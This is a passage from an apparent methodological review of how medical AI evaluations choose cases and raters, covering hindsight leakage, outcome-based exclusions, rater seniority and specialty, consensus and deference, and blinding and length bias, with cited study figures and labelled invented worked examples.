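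This matters less for the family-medicine clinicians than it first appears, because they treat all kinds of patients and the researchers also call their cohort "general medicine". An orthopaedic surgeon is less likely to be a good judge of a patient whose only link to orthopaedics is a line in a scan report.

### Diagnosis codes and clinician screening

Researchers could instead select cases by the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign for billing and statistics. Codes don't depend on how a note happens to be worded, but the heart-attack patient may still have obesity coded as a secondary diagnosis. Requiring obesity to be the main diagnosis would exclude him, along with many patients whose weight complicated their treatment for something else. Selecting by final diagnosis also removes false alarms, so a set of confirmed spinal infections can't show how a model handles back pain that looks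 like an infection but turns out to be a strained muscle.

Clinicians can choose cases by reading them. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) began with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford, in which primary care doctors wrote to specialists for advice. Three physicians read random samples and picked 149 clinically significant cases with enough detail. They changed ages, laboratory values and other details to protect patients. Specialists then reviewed each case, and it entered the benchmark only if all of them approved both the case and its recommendations. The final set had 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties.

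Careful screening makes cases tidier. Wu and colleagues contrast their consultations, which contain gaps and distractions, with vignettes edited for clarity. But their first readers screened for sufficient detail, and in 61% of cases the specialists made minor changes to the recommendations or added missing facts. The researchers acknowledge that the added information may have helped both models and physicians. Their set is still closer to practice than most vignettes, but it covers only outpatient problems, and a model that does well on it may do worse on consultations the readers rejected as too vague.

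Screening is also slow, so some teams use a model for the first pass. *LiveClin* (2026), a clinical benchmark, used an AI system to reduce 2,092 candidates to 1,869, removing only about one in nine. Physicians matched to each disease category then reviewed the rest.

### How off-topic cases dilute a result

Suppose raters prefer a model's answer in 70% of true obesity cases and 45% of all other cases. The table shows what a study would report for an "obesity" cohort of 100 cases under each filter. All the numbers are invented.

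| Filter | Obesity cases | Other cases | Reported win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 40 | 60 | 55.0% |
| Diagnosis codes | 70 | 30 | 62.5% |
| Clinician screening | 95 | 5 | 68.8% |

The keyword filter mixes the cases named in the heading with other cases. The model is far ahead of its rival on the named cases, but looks only slightly better on the mixed set. If the model did better on the other cases, the same mixture would overstate its performance on the named ones.

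Off-topic cases also shrink the measured differences between specialties. If half the cases in each of two cohorts were off-topic, and the model did equally well on those in both, the reported gap would be half the true one. Loose keywords are therefore unlikely to explain the large gap between the spine and obesity results. A simple remedy would be to ask raters whether each case belongs to their specialty and report results for on-topic and off-topic cases separately.

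### Leaving out patients who died or came back

Nagar and colleagues excluded every admission that was followed by death or readmission within two years. They took their reference answers from what the hospital did next, so they wanted the later record to be "a high-fidelity care trajectory rather than a record of downstream harm". The worry is reasonable, because if a doctor's mistake killed the patient, a model scored against that doctor's actions would get credit for repeating the mistake.

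But two years without a readmission reflects a patient's health at least as much as the quality of care. People with heart failure, advanced cancer or failing kidneys often return to hospital after excellent treatment, while a healthy 30-year-old can survive a poor decision. The rule therefore removes many of the sickest patients and still leaves some bad decisions in the answer key. It may also miss readmissions to other hospitals, since the database covers only one.

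As a result, the panel saw few cases in which care went badly. Its verdicts can't show whether the model would have spotted a deteriorating patient whom the hospital team had missed, which is where a second opinion could help most. A low rate of dangerous answers would also be weaker evidence of safety in such a set, because the model has fewer chances to do serious harm.

To measure how much is at stake in a set of cases, Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Repeating this calculation before and after the two-year exclusion would show how much risk the rule had removed. Researchers could also keep the patients who did badly and have clinicians write the reference answers for those cases, instead of copying them from the record.

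### Where the record stops

A model that sees the whole record can read the outcome instead of predicting it. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) cites a review of 92 studies that used MIMIC data to predict events during a hospital stay. Of these, 37 used diagnosis codes that the hospital finalised only after the patient went home. The paper also reports that Google's Gemma-3-27B, when given complete records, ordered 0.67 fewer immediate tests and 0.53 more treatments per case at admission than when it received the information step by step. The complete records already included later findings, which reduced the need for tests.

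Researchers can prevent this by cutting the record, as Nagar and colleagues did. They drew each cut at random from a bell curve centred on the middle event of the stay, with a standard deviation of one sixth of the number of events. In a stay with 600 recorded events, about 68% of cuts would fall between events 200 and 400, and only about 2% before event 100. The cuts do range from triage to discharge, as the researchers say, but few fall in the first hours, when the diagnosis is often least certain. Because the method counts events rather than hours, cuts will also tend to fall in periods of intensive monitoring.

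Cases can be cut off at fixed points that match the moments when doctors have to decide. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) tested models on randomly selected emergency patients at triage, at the first evaluation by a physician and at admission. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) rescored the answers and reproduced the original finding that diagnostic accuracy rose from triage to admission. A single score for cases cut off at different points would hide that rise.

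Cutting the record doesn't remove every clue. Nagar and colleagues also deleted diagnosis codes from the part that the model saw. Other researchers replace the name of the disease with a placeholder, but this can make the diagnosis easier to identify. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, simple text classifiers identified the diagnosis category from 49.1% of untouched summaries and 52.5% of summaries with placeholders, probably because the number and position of the placeholders were informative. When the words were deleted instead, the figure was 49.5%. Language models did about equally well either way.

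The doctors' suspicions are harder to remove from the cases. One of the hospital study's published examples concerns a cardiology patient whose prescriptions include nitroglycerin, aspirin and clopidogrel. The question is which test is needed to monitor possible cardiac complications, and the reference answer is an electrocardiogram and a blood test for heart damage. The prescriptions give away this answer because they show that the doctors already suspected a heart problem.

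*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) treats evidence of doctors' suspicions in the record as a separate problem from leaked future information. Researchers can prevent the leak by freezing the record as it stood when the question arose, but the frozen record will still contain what the doctors suspected. A model can fairly use this evidence, since a ward doctor would see the same prescriptions. However, it limits what researchers can conclude, because a model that recommends a heart test for a patient already on heart drugs might not have suspected heart disease without seeing those prescriptions.

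Information about later events can also leak into the marking. Nagar and colleagues found a few rubric criteria that referred to such events and so could penalise an answer that was sensible at the time.

### Caps and skipped cases

Raters' time is limited, so studies usually cap the number of cases just before rating. Nagar and colleagues cut both cohorts to a similar workload but don't explain how they chose which cases to keep. Hand-picking cases could favour a model, whereas choosing them at random would only make the results less precise. Each admission supplied up to four questions, on diagnosis, treatment, procedures and handling uncertainty. There were therefore fewer patients than cases, especially for spine, where 103 rated cases came from 37 people.

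Raters then filtered the cases again. The researchers instructed them to skip any case they felt unqualified to judge, and raters could separately reject a case as invalid. Skipping a kidney problem makes the spine cohort more relevant, but surgeons may also skip the hardest cases, and different surgeons may skip different ones. The researchers report the rejections but not the skips, so readers can't tell how much the raters corrected the keyword filter.

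### The right diagnosis from forty words

Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the first 10 tokens (words or parts of words) of a case record, then the first 20, then 30 and so on, and asked for an answer each time. The cases included 50 NEJM conferences published from 2025 onward, after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised them. An automated grader, trained on physicians' scores, marked the answers.

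A typical case presentation has about 1,600 tokens. Given 50 or fewer, about 40 words, GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis in a list of ten for 42% of the cases (21). The figure fell to 14% when only the top three diagnoses counted, and to 12% (6 cases) when only the first counted.

Some correct diagnoses depend more on which cases journals publish than on the patient's details. Given only the words "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this", GPT-5 correctly ranked anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis, a rare autoimmune inflammation of the brain, first, although the text contained no symptoms. The disease is known for affecting young women and makes a good teaching case, so it is a far better guess for a patient in a medical journal than for a 19-year-old in an ordinary emergency department.

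The grader was also too generous at times. It gave GPT-5 full marks on the case of a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart, although GPT-5 had listed an overactive thyroid and two heart rhythm disorders. The correct diagnosis was a hole between the esophagus and the sac around the heart, a complication of an earlier heart procedure. Buckley and colleagues call this case borderline, which seems too lenient.

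The written vignettes were easier still. GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the available marks within 50 tokens on all four diagnostic vignettes and on four of five questions about managing patients. On three of the four diagnostic vignettes, it earned this score without listing the correct diagnosis. The diagnostic rubric gives marks for proposing plausible diagnoses and arguing for and against them, so a well-argued wrong answer can score highly. In the management vignettes, the question often contained the information the model needed. One question was whether to drain fluid from the abdomen and chest, and the words "alcoholic cirrh" were enough for a good general answer.

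Buckley and colleagues suggest that models match a few details to a typical patient, and that rubrics may reward good guesses. Doctors also recognise patterns, so an early correct guess isn't a fault in the model, but a high score shouldn't be taken as evidence that the model weighed the whole case. The researchers recommend revealing information in stages and giving credit when a model revises its first impression appropriately.

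A simpler precaution is to also run each case with only its opening sentence and the question, and report that score next to the score for the full case. This would be worth doing for the hospital study, where the question about the surgical patient's painkillers already named the two drugs whose risks the answer had to identify.

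## Choosing raters by specialty and seniority

Once researchers have their cases, they have to decide who will judge the answers. Doctors know what happens when somebody acts on an answer, which is a better reason to use them than their knowledge of medical facts. Kocaman and colleagues argue for doctors partly on the ground that they know more than the models, citing research in which medical professionals answered 82.3% of a set of questions correctly, against 64.3% for Claude 3 and 55.8% for GPT-4. Newer models, however, outscore physicians on tests such as HealthBench Professional. Different doctors know the consequences for different patients, so the choice of raters can change the verdict.

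### Specialists and generalists

Specialists are better placed to rate a model's diagnoses, because a doctor who can't diagnose a disease will struggle to notice that a model has missed it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians tried to diagnose the same five cases. On the first attempt, the scores of attending haematologists and attending physicians from other specialties differed significantly (P = .03), presumably because the haematologists recognised more of the diseases. Seniority is an unlikely explanation, since the two groups held similar rank.

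The differences between groups disappeared after the physicians saw the model's suggested diagnoses. That is encouraging for a diagnostic aid but worrying for a rating study, because a generalist who reads the model's answer before forming an opinion may adopt it and then mark it as correct.

The argument for generalist raters is that generalists are often the ones who read the model's answers. A family doctor who asks a model about a rash needs instructions that a family doctor can follow. A dermatologist may fill in a missing step without noticing the gap, or approve a test that the family doctor can't order. How much specialty affects ratings is also uncertain, since Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect of matching physicians' specialties to the cases in HealthBench.

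Some conditions need care from several specialties. The panel in *Evaluation of performance of generative large language models for stroke care* had a specialist in stroke surgery, two emergency physicians and a general practitioner. This is a sensible mix for stroke, because emergency physicians focus on the first hour and general practitioners on the following years. But one surgeon and one general practitioner are too few to show how the two groups differ in their ratings.

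### Local and distant raters

Local raters know which drugs the pharmacy stocks and which tests patients can afford, but they may also mistake local habit for good medicine. Sengupta and Panda (2025), in *Divergent Realities*, asked ten dermatologists in India to write treatment plans for five invented patients. The dermatologists then scored one another's plans and those from OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 models, without knowing who had written each one. The dermatologists' plans averaged 7.62 out of 10, while o3's averaged 6.97 and ranked eleventh of the twelve planners.

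Sengupta and Panda suspect that o3 suggested new drugs or unusual strategies that aren't yet widely available in India. Raters had instructions to assume no constraints, but they may have marked such plans down out of habit. If so, the low score is misleading for clinics elsewhere that can get the drug, though still useful to a clinic in Kolkata that can't. This explanation remains a guess, because no dermatologists from other countries rated the plans. The raters had also just written their own plan for each patient, and may have preferred plans that resembled it.

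Raters from other countries can expose outdated local practice, and a company that sells its model in many countries needs their opinion anyway. *A temporally Anchored Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Metabolic and Bariatric Surgery* describes a panel of five surgeons and two dietitians from the US, Canada, the UK, Iran and Brazil, all of whom rated every answer to 105 questions. Averaging their scores reduces the influence of any one country's habits, but at least three of the five countries had only one rater.

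*Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* (Brooks, Blankson and colleagues, January 2026) surveyed 52 physicians to compare preferences between regions. Each physician read three questions that patients had posted on a Reddit forum and ranked three unlabelled answers to each, from best (1) to worst (3). The answers came from GPT-4, Meta AI and a verified physician who had replied on the forum. GPT-4 had an average rank of 1.63, Meta AI 1.83 and the physicians 2.53. GPT-4's answer ranked above the physician's in 118 of 150 comparisons.

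The forum physicians came last in every region, but Europe and a category called "Americas" had only one rater each, compared with 25 in North America, 13 in Africa and 8 in Asia. The reported European preference for Meta AI is therefore one person's opinion about three questions. That person's average rank for Meta AI is 1.33 in the abstract and 1.67 in the main text. For the one rater in the Americas, the abstract reports 1.75, which cannot be the average of three whole-number ranks.

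Experience made little visible difference to the rankings. GPT-4's average rank was 1.58 among the 28 physicians with less than five years in practice and 1.56 among the six with 10 to 15 years. The nine physicians with more than 15 years also put the forum physicians last. These groups are too small to rule out a moderate effect of experience, and they judged different material because each physician received a random selection of questions.

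Brooks and colleagues ran no statistical tests on the subgroups and call the differences between them descriptive. But they claim in their discussion that region and years of practice influence physicians' opinions, which the data can't support. They recruited through professional contacts, who passed on an invitation that mentioned a comparison of physicians with AI. They acknowledge that doctors already interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. The survey is reasonable evidence that a group of mostly young physicians preferred two models' answers over replies on a forum, where doctors write for free and often briefly.

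### Juniors and seniors

Junior doctors will often be the ones using the model. In many hospitals they write the discharge summaries and look things up at night, so they will notice if an answer assumes knowledge they don't have. They are also easier to recruit. Senior doctors have seen more patients, including some with rare complications, and may catch an error that a junior has never had reason to learn about. In the study of rare blood diseases, the first-attempt scores of doctors just out of residency differed significantly from those of consultant haematologists (P = .004). But a consultant who hasn't written a discharge summary for ten years may misjudge whether a draft would save time.

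"Senior" has no fixed meaning in these studies. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, recruited four junior and four senior doctors at a Dutch academic hospital. They set the cutoff at five years of clinical experience, so their seniors could include doctors finishing residency. In a Chinese study of blood counts, the juniors each had five years of experience and the seniors had more than ten.

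*Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1* (Ye, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested the three models on 100 blood-count reports from patients with blood diseases. Each model had to explain the analyser's warnings, list abnormal results, relate them to one another, suggest diagnoses and recommend what to do next. Two junior and two senior laboratory physicians scored every answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including accuracy and safety, producing 36,000 scores.

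The researchers calculated agreement separately for the two juniors and the two seniors. For Grok 4, only the seniors reached an ICC of 0.75, the paper's threshold for excellent agreement, and only on accuracy (0.782) and safety (0.825). For GPT-5, agreement was lowest between the juniors on clarity (0.602). These figures describe the reliability of the average of two raters' scores. By the Spearman-Brown formula, one junior's clarity scores for GPT-5 would have a reliability of about 0.43.

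Ye and colleagues averaged all four raters' scores to compare the models and did not report separate means for juniors and seniors in the text. They compared how often juniors and seniors gave scores below 3. For Grok 4's diagnoses, each group gave 13 such scores out of 1,200. For its advice on what to do next, seniors gave 46 (3.8%) and juniors gave 30 (2.5%).

This is weak evidence that seniors catch more errors, though it appears in a task where experience ought to help. Each rater gave an answer six scores, so one senior who marked three answers down on all six could account for the whole difference. Even if all the scores were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The training may also have hidden a real difference. Before the study, all four raters scored 20 practice reports and repeated the exercise until they reached consensus and a kappa of at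 least 0.7. If this taught the juniors to score like the seniors, little difference would remain in the main study.

Laboratory physicians are well placed to judge whether a model's interpretation of an analyser's warning is correct, but judging advice about urgent treatment is closer to a haematologist's work. Ye and colleagues recommend that haematology experts review a model's diagnoses and treatment advice before anyone uses them.

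Other studies don't show that senior raters are consistently stricter. *Retrieval-augmented clinical decision support for structured hip-joint disease assessment* reports that consultants gave an AI tool an average of 4.39 out of 5 for diagnostic precision, while residents and fellows gave it 3.51. Consultants also gave higher scores for recognising features on scans and for the logic of the treatment plan. The paper calls this "consistent with more experienced evaluators applying more stringent quality criteria", but the higher scores show that the consultants were more lenient.

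Seniority may also change which model a rater prefers. In *Supporting Radiology Resident Education and Clinical Decision-Making With Large Language Models*, junior residents rated ChatGPT-o1, but not DeepSeek-R1, significantly higher than senior residents did.

Some scoring methods can't show whether senior raters are stricter. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, Kang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had 23 experts rank five models' answers to parents' questions about surgery for a birth defect of the penis. They grouped the experts by junior, intermediate and senior title. Each expert gave out the same total of 15 points across the five models, so no group could be harsher overall. The rankings could still show whether the groups preferred different models, but the study was open to nurses as well as doctors, so a difference between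 titles could partly reflect a difference between professions.

### A scale based on careers

A study can also include seniority in its scoring scale. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite the Medieval framework as a precedent for their work. Chen, Cai and colleagues published Medieval in *Communications Medicine* in 2026. In the preprint, *An interdisciplinary, randomized, single-blind evaluation of state-of-the-art large language models*, 27 specialists with an average of 25.9 years in practice judged seven models on 685 real and simulated cases from 13 subspecialties.

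The raters scored medical strength from 0 to 10 on a scale tied to career stages. The researchers defined a score above 9.5 as the proficiency of a leading expert and 4 or below as incompetence. The best models scored about 6.0, which the researchers equate with a physician six years after qualifying. The panel also rated the seriousness of any fabrications from 0 to 5, and recorded 40 instances. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest raw scores, but DeepSeek R1 came out ahead after the researchers adjusted for factors such as answer length.

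A scale like this gives the scores a meaning doctors can picture. They can more easily judge whether they would expect an answer from a colleague six years into practice than whether it deserves a 6 or a 7. The very experienced panel also makes sense for a set that includes rare conditions. But a rater with 26 years in practice was at the six-year stage two decades ago, and has to guess what such a physician would write today. The comparison seems to rest on that guess, since the preprint's summary mentions no answers from physicians at that stage. A blinded test that included answers from six-year physicians would show whether those answers score 6.

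The panel's 27 people cover 13 subspecialties, with about two people in each. A model's low score in one subspecialty could therefore reflect one strict rater.

### Why one senior and one junior are not enough

Many studies recruit one senior and one junior per specialty, as the hospital study did, and hope to learn something about experience. This can't work, because rank and person are then the same variable. The difference between the two raters' average scores is

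$$\text{gap} = \text{effect of rank} + (\text{senior's personal habits} - \text{junior's personal habits})$$

The study measures only the gap between the raters' scores. If the senior scores half a point lower, that might be because seniors are stricter, or because this senior was already just as strict as a student. Even after 10,000 cases, the researchers would know the size of the gap very precisely but not its cause.

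The same problem affects comparators. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* tested three models against one chief physician and one attending physician on prenatal diagnosis. The attending answered 80% of the questions correctly, fewer than the chief or any of the models. The paper concludes that the models' medical knowledge has surpassed that of mid-career physicians, but the result shows only that the models outscored one such physician.

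Having several raters at each rank lets researchers compare the gap between ranks with the differences among raters of the same rank. Suppose the average scores of raters of equal rank have a standard deviation of 0.4 points on a 5-point scale, and everyone scores enough cases for other noise to average out. The 0.4 is invented, but the same arithmetic applies to other values.

| Raters in each rank | Standard deviation of the gap if rank has no effect | Gap needed for significance at the 5% level |
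|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | cannot be calculated |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

With two raters in each rank, as in the blood-count study, seniors would have to score answers 1.72 points lower before the researchers could confidently attribute the difference to seniority. That is a very large difference on a 5-point scale. Two raters per rank are better than one mainly because the researchers can see how unreliable the comparison is.

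A study designed to find a seniority effect could recruit six juniors and six seniors from each of two specialties, across several hospitals. All 24 would rate the same 60 answers, say two models' answers to 30 cases. At five minutes an answer, each rater would need five hours. The cases would have to suit both specialties. For example, an orthopaedic surgeon and a family doctor might both see an overweight patient with back pain. If each specialty rated only its own cases, the researchers couldn't tell whether a difference in ratings came from the specialty or the cases.

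They could also plant known errors in some of the answers, half of them common mistakes and half rare ones. If senior raters are better at catching rare errors, their advantage should be larger on the rare half. This would test the main argument for senior raters directly, whereas average scores mostly reflect how generous each rater is. They would have to analyze the 24 raters as the sample, not the 1,440 verdicts.

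The study of rare blood diseases comes close to this design. Seven physicians at each of four levels worked on the same five cases, although they were making diagnoses, not rating a model's answers. Even with this design, a difference between seniors and juniors could come from their generation instead of their experience, because today's seniors trained in a different era.

### Few raters or many

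A small panel is easier to train, and each member can rate more cases. It is also easier to find, which may be why seven published studies used only 11 graders in total. A large panel averages out raters' personal habits, and how much that helps depends on what they have to judge. In *CDTD-Agent*, 30 senior clinicians scored treatment recommendations for a diabetes case on eight dimensions, and the ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.045 to 0.771.

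One clinician's score is already fairly informative when its reliability is 0.771, but almost pure noise when it is 0.045. Even the average of all 30 clinicians' scores would then have a reliability of only about 0.59, and the researchers would do better to define the dimension more clearly than to recruit another 30 clinicians. All 30 also rated the same patient, so the averages, though precise, may not hold for the next one.

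Extra raters matter most for rare, serious errors. Kang and colleagues had eight reviewers, seven of them senior specialists, check 50 answers for safety. The reviewers raised nine "severe" flags across five answers, so on average fewer than two of the eight flagged each of those answers. Seniority alone didn't make them agree on which answers were dangerous. A randomly chosen pair would, on average, have missed more than half of the five. Some of the flags may have been false alarms, but in a study with only two reviewers, most would never have come up for discussion.

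### Recruitment and independence

It makes sense for developers to use their own clinicians, because they understand the product and can spend weeks on the task. Kocaman and colleagues, whose company trained one of the models they tested, chose a board with experience in both clinical practice and medical AI. These raters may spot typical model errors faster than other doctors, but they may also recognise the company's model from its style, and they have an interest in its success.

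In the Dutch study, Epic, which makes the hospital's record system, supplied the summarising tool but had no part in the study's design, the selection of cases or the analysis. None of the raters had used the tool before. These safeguards are good but incomplete, because the researchers work for a hospital that has since put the tool into routine use.

Raters who helped to build the test aren't fully independent, even if they have no ties to the developer. *Evaluation of the accuracy of large language models*, a study of questions about bone cancer, set out unusually clear criteria for its two raters. Both were attending physicians with more than five years of experience and a good knowledge of a standard set of US cancer guidelines, and neither had helped to write the questions or test the models. The bariatric panel was less strict, as two of its seven members had contributed to the original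 pool of questions, though they took no part in choosing the final 105.

Readers also need to know how the researchers found raters who met the criteria. Ye and colleagues picked their four at random from eligible staff at four hospital campuses, which at least kept them from choosing friends. Sengupta and Panda invited theirs personally. Personal invitations are often the only way to recruit unpaid specialists, but people who know the researchers may share their views about AI. A useful report would state each rater's specialty, years in practice, current clinical work, any payment, and any connection with the developer or the cases.

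### When juniors and seniors settle disagreements

Some studies use seniority to resolve disagreements. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, two specialists rated each answer without seeing the other's rating. When they disagreed, they searched the medical literature and reached a consensus in discussion with a third, senior physician from the same specialty. The search lets the physicians draw on published evidence as well as opinion, and the senior physician may know why a guideline doesn't fit the patient.

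Junior raters may defer to senior ones. Suppose a junior has flagged a drug dose as harmful and a senior has passed it. The junior may depend on the senior for references or shifts, and will expect the senior to know more. If the junior gives way, the final record shows two doctors in agreement and omits the flag. Deferring improves the verdict when the junior was wrong, but a junior who prescribes the drug every week may know the dose better than a senior who supervises. If juniors usually defer, their verdicts will add little to the study, because those that remain will mainly be ones the seniors already agreed with.

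Bokov and colleagues cite observational research on cancer teams as evidence that group discussion doesn't guarantee a correct decision. This research supports caution about consensus in general, but it doesn't show that rank causes groups to make wrong decisions, or how often this happens when doctors rate a model's answers.

With little extra work, researchers could check whether juniors defer to rank by keeping every verdict from before the discussion and recording who changed their mind. If juniors gave way in 40 of 50 disagreements, outside experts could then judge those 50 answers without knowing who had held which view. If the experts sided with the juniors in about half of them, rank rather than evidence had decided some of the disagreements. The researchers could also have raters exchange written reasons anonymously before they meet, so that they consider the senior's argument without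 knowing whose it is.

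## Blinding and successive rounds of review

A colleague's rank can sway a rater, and so can knowing which model wrote an answer, what a colleague thought of it or which result the researchers hope for. Many studies don't report hiding even the answer's source. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, a review of 142 studies, found that 41 reported blinding their raters, 20 reported not blinding them and 80 didn't specify either. Some of those 80 probably hid the source, but readers can't tell which.

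### What to hide and how to hide it

Rating software usually hides the author by labelling the answers A and B, but the name may still appear elsewhere, such as in a file name or a spreadsheet column. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a trial in which doctors diagnosed simulated patients with and without an AI assistant. The web application recorded the study condition, time and length of every consultation, and the researchers removed all three from the data before other physicians judged the diagnoses. The length could reveal the condition even without the label, since a doctor who stops to read an assistant's suggestions may take longer.

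When raters compare two answers side by side, the software should place them left and right at random. If one model's answer always appeared on the left, a rater who recognised the model once could identify it in every later case. The order of the cases should also be random and differ between raters. Raters get tired, so if they all judged one model's answers first and the other's last, the effect of fatigue would look like a difference between the models.

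Raters shouldn't see one another's verdicts before giving their own. A rater who sees that a colleague gave an answer 4 out of 5 may copy that score, and the study would then record one opinion twice.

The study's hypothesis is harder to hide, because the raters are often the people who hold it. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, two of the authors scored the diagnoses for the published NEJM cases. All of those diagnoses came from OpenAI's o1-preview model, so the raters must have known what they were scoring. The resulting bias is probably limited, because they were comparing each list with a known correct diagnosis. A rater's hopes can affect the score more on a question such as whether a treatment plan is sensible. Researchers can give outside raters neutral instructions, but the hospital study's instructions mentioned "our model response".

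Some features of an answer, such as its language, can't be hidden from a rater who reads the original. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026) had six models work through the same 30 patient cases in English and in Polish, and two physicians scored the answers. If the physicians expected the Polish answers to be worse, they could have scored them lower for that reason. Translating all the answers into one language before rating would hide the difference, but a good translator might also improve a clumsy answer.

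### How an answer gives away its author

Models write differently from doctors, so a rater can often tell which of them wrote an answer without seeing a name. The most obvious sign is length. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, notes that AI responses tend to be longer than physicians'. In a 2023 comparison of ChatGPT with doctors who had replied to patients on a social media forum, the raters saw no names but could usually have identified ChatGPT's answers by their length. HealthDay's *Artificial intelligence is coming to a medical practice near you* gives the length of ChatGPT's answers as 168 to 245 words and that of the doctors' as 17 to 62.

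Layout and phrasing can also reveal whether a model or a doctor wrote an answer. A model may use headings and bullet points, restate the question and close with an offer of more help. A busy doctor may abbreviate, misspell a drug name or answer in one line. A short program can remove the layout clues by turning every answer into plain paragraphs. Length is harder to fix, because an editor who cuts a model's answer from 240 words to 60 has to decide which advice to drop, and the raters then judge the editor's work as well. Giving the doctor and the model the same word limit before they write avoids this.

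Matching the answers in format and length also changes what the study measures. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors will like a product should show them the product's usual answers, including headings. Plain text of equal length is a fairer test of whether the model knows as much medicine as a specialist.

### Asking raters to guess

The simplest check on blinding is to ask raters who wrote each answer. In *Doctor AI?*, a pilot study of questions that older patients often ask, a clinician rated answers from an AI system and from three clinicians. The AI's answers had the highest overall rating, 4.6 out of 5, but the rater identified them correctly 80% of the time. If the task was to pick one answer out of four, guessing would have succeeded 25% of the time. It is unclear how much of the 4.6 came from recognising the author, and results from a single rater are weak evidence about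 clinicians in general.

A study should ask raters which replies they think an AI wrote only after they have judged all of them, since raters who know that the question is coming may read for clues instead of content. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), a study of replies to people seeking advice about their well-being, followed this order. Expert raters judged four unlabelled replies to each of two posts. At the end, they saw all the replies again and marked the ones they thought an AI had written.

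The results of a guessing test can be hard to interpret. *Superhuman performance* also had two blinded physicians rate diagnoses that two models and two doctors had written for emergency patients. When asked for the source, the raters could answer "Can't tell", and they did so 83.5% and 84.6% of the time. The paper reports their guessing accuracy as 14.8% and 2.7%, and concludes that the blinding succeeded.

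If all these percentages are shares of the same total, the first physician guessed wrong only 1.7% of the time, so about nine in ten of that physician's guesses were right. About eight in ten of the second physician's guesses were wrong. If the accuracy figures instead cover only the guesses, both physicians did much worse than chance. That would be odd, because a rater who is wrong 97% of the time can tell the two groups apart and has swapped their names. On either reading, the blinding seems to have held for most answers and failed for some. "Can't tell" is also an easy choice for a rater who has a hunch but doesn't want to defend it. Requiring a guess and a confidence rating would have been more informative.

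Correct guesses don't always mean that the blinding failed. Patients in drug trials sometimes guess that they received the real drug because they got better, and a rater may similarly identify a model by the quality of its answers.

Raters' guesses about who wrote a text can matter even when they are wrong. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists judged psychological advice without knowing its source and couldn't distinguish AI from expert advice. They rated the AI's advice higher on emotional and motivational empathy. Yet the odds of a favourable rating were at least six times lower for advice they believed came from an AI, and about 94% preferred the advice they attributed to an expert, regardless of who wrote it.

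The raters may have marked advice down because they thought an AI wrote it, or they may have disliked it first and then attributed it to an AI. The study measured both opinions in the same people, so it can't separate these explanations. If the guesses are unrelated to the true source, neither source gains on average, but prejudice against suspected AI advice would still make the ratings noisier.

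### Checking for side and length

A rater who isn't reading carefully may favor the answer on one side of the screen. Suppose a rater gives 200 verdicts, none of them ties, and picks the left answer 116 times. If the software placed the answers at random and the rater ignored position, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time.

Random placement stops a rater's habit of picking one side from favouring one model, but the habit still hides real differences. If a rater picks the left answer without reading in 30% of cases and prefers the model in 80% of the rest, the model's win rate falls from 80% to 71%. Researchers should test each rater separately for this habit, because one who favours the left and another who favours the right would cancel out in the total. They can also show a few pairs twice with the sides swapped, since a rater who chooses the left answer both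 times has contradicted their first choice.

A length-controlled win rate estimates how often raters would prefer a model if both answers were equally long. One way to calculate it is to fit the equation

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,d$$

to the verdicts. Here $p$ is the probability that a rater prefers the model, and $d$ is the number of characters, in thousands, by which its answer is longer. The fit gives $b$, which measures how much raters reward length, and $a$, which describes the model's advantage at equal length.

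With invented values of $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$, a model whose answers are 2,000 characters longer than the other model's wins 86% of comparisons. Setting $d$ to zero gives a length-controlled win rate of 55%, which removes most of the lead.

This correction needs comparisons in which the two answers are about the same length. If one model nearly always writes more, as CLR-voyance-8B did against GPT-5, the equation has to predict verdicts that the raters never gave. It can also correct too much, because a longer reply to the woman starting insulin may win by including the warning signs of low blood sugar, which should count in its favor. Researchers should therefore publish both the raw and corrected win rates.

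### What happens when raters know the source

In an unblinded study, it is often unclear which way knowing the source of the outputs biased the ratings. In *Exploring the Role of AI in Managing Treatment Recommendations for Lymphedema*, 67 doctors and therapists from 11 countries rated treatment recommendations that they knew came from ChatGPT. The paper acknowledges that novelty could have raised the ratings or scepticism could have lowered them. It suggests reading the results as clinicians' perceptions of AI-generated advice, which seems right.

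Researchers can measure the bias by showing everyone the same text and randomly varying the stated author. Any average difference in the ratings must then come from the label or from chance. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports two preregistered studies in which laypeople found identical medical advice less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI, even if it also mentioned a physician. They were also less willing to follow it.

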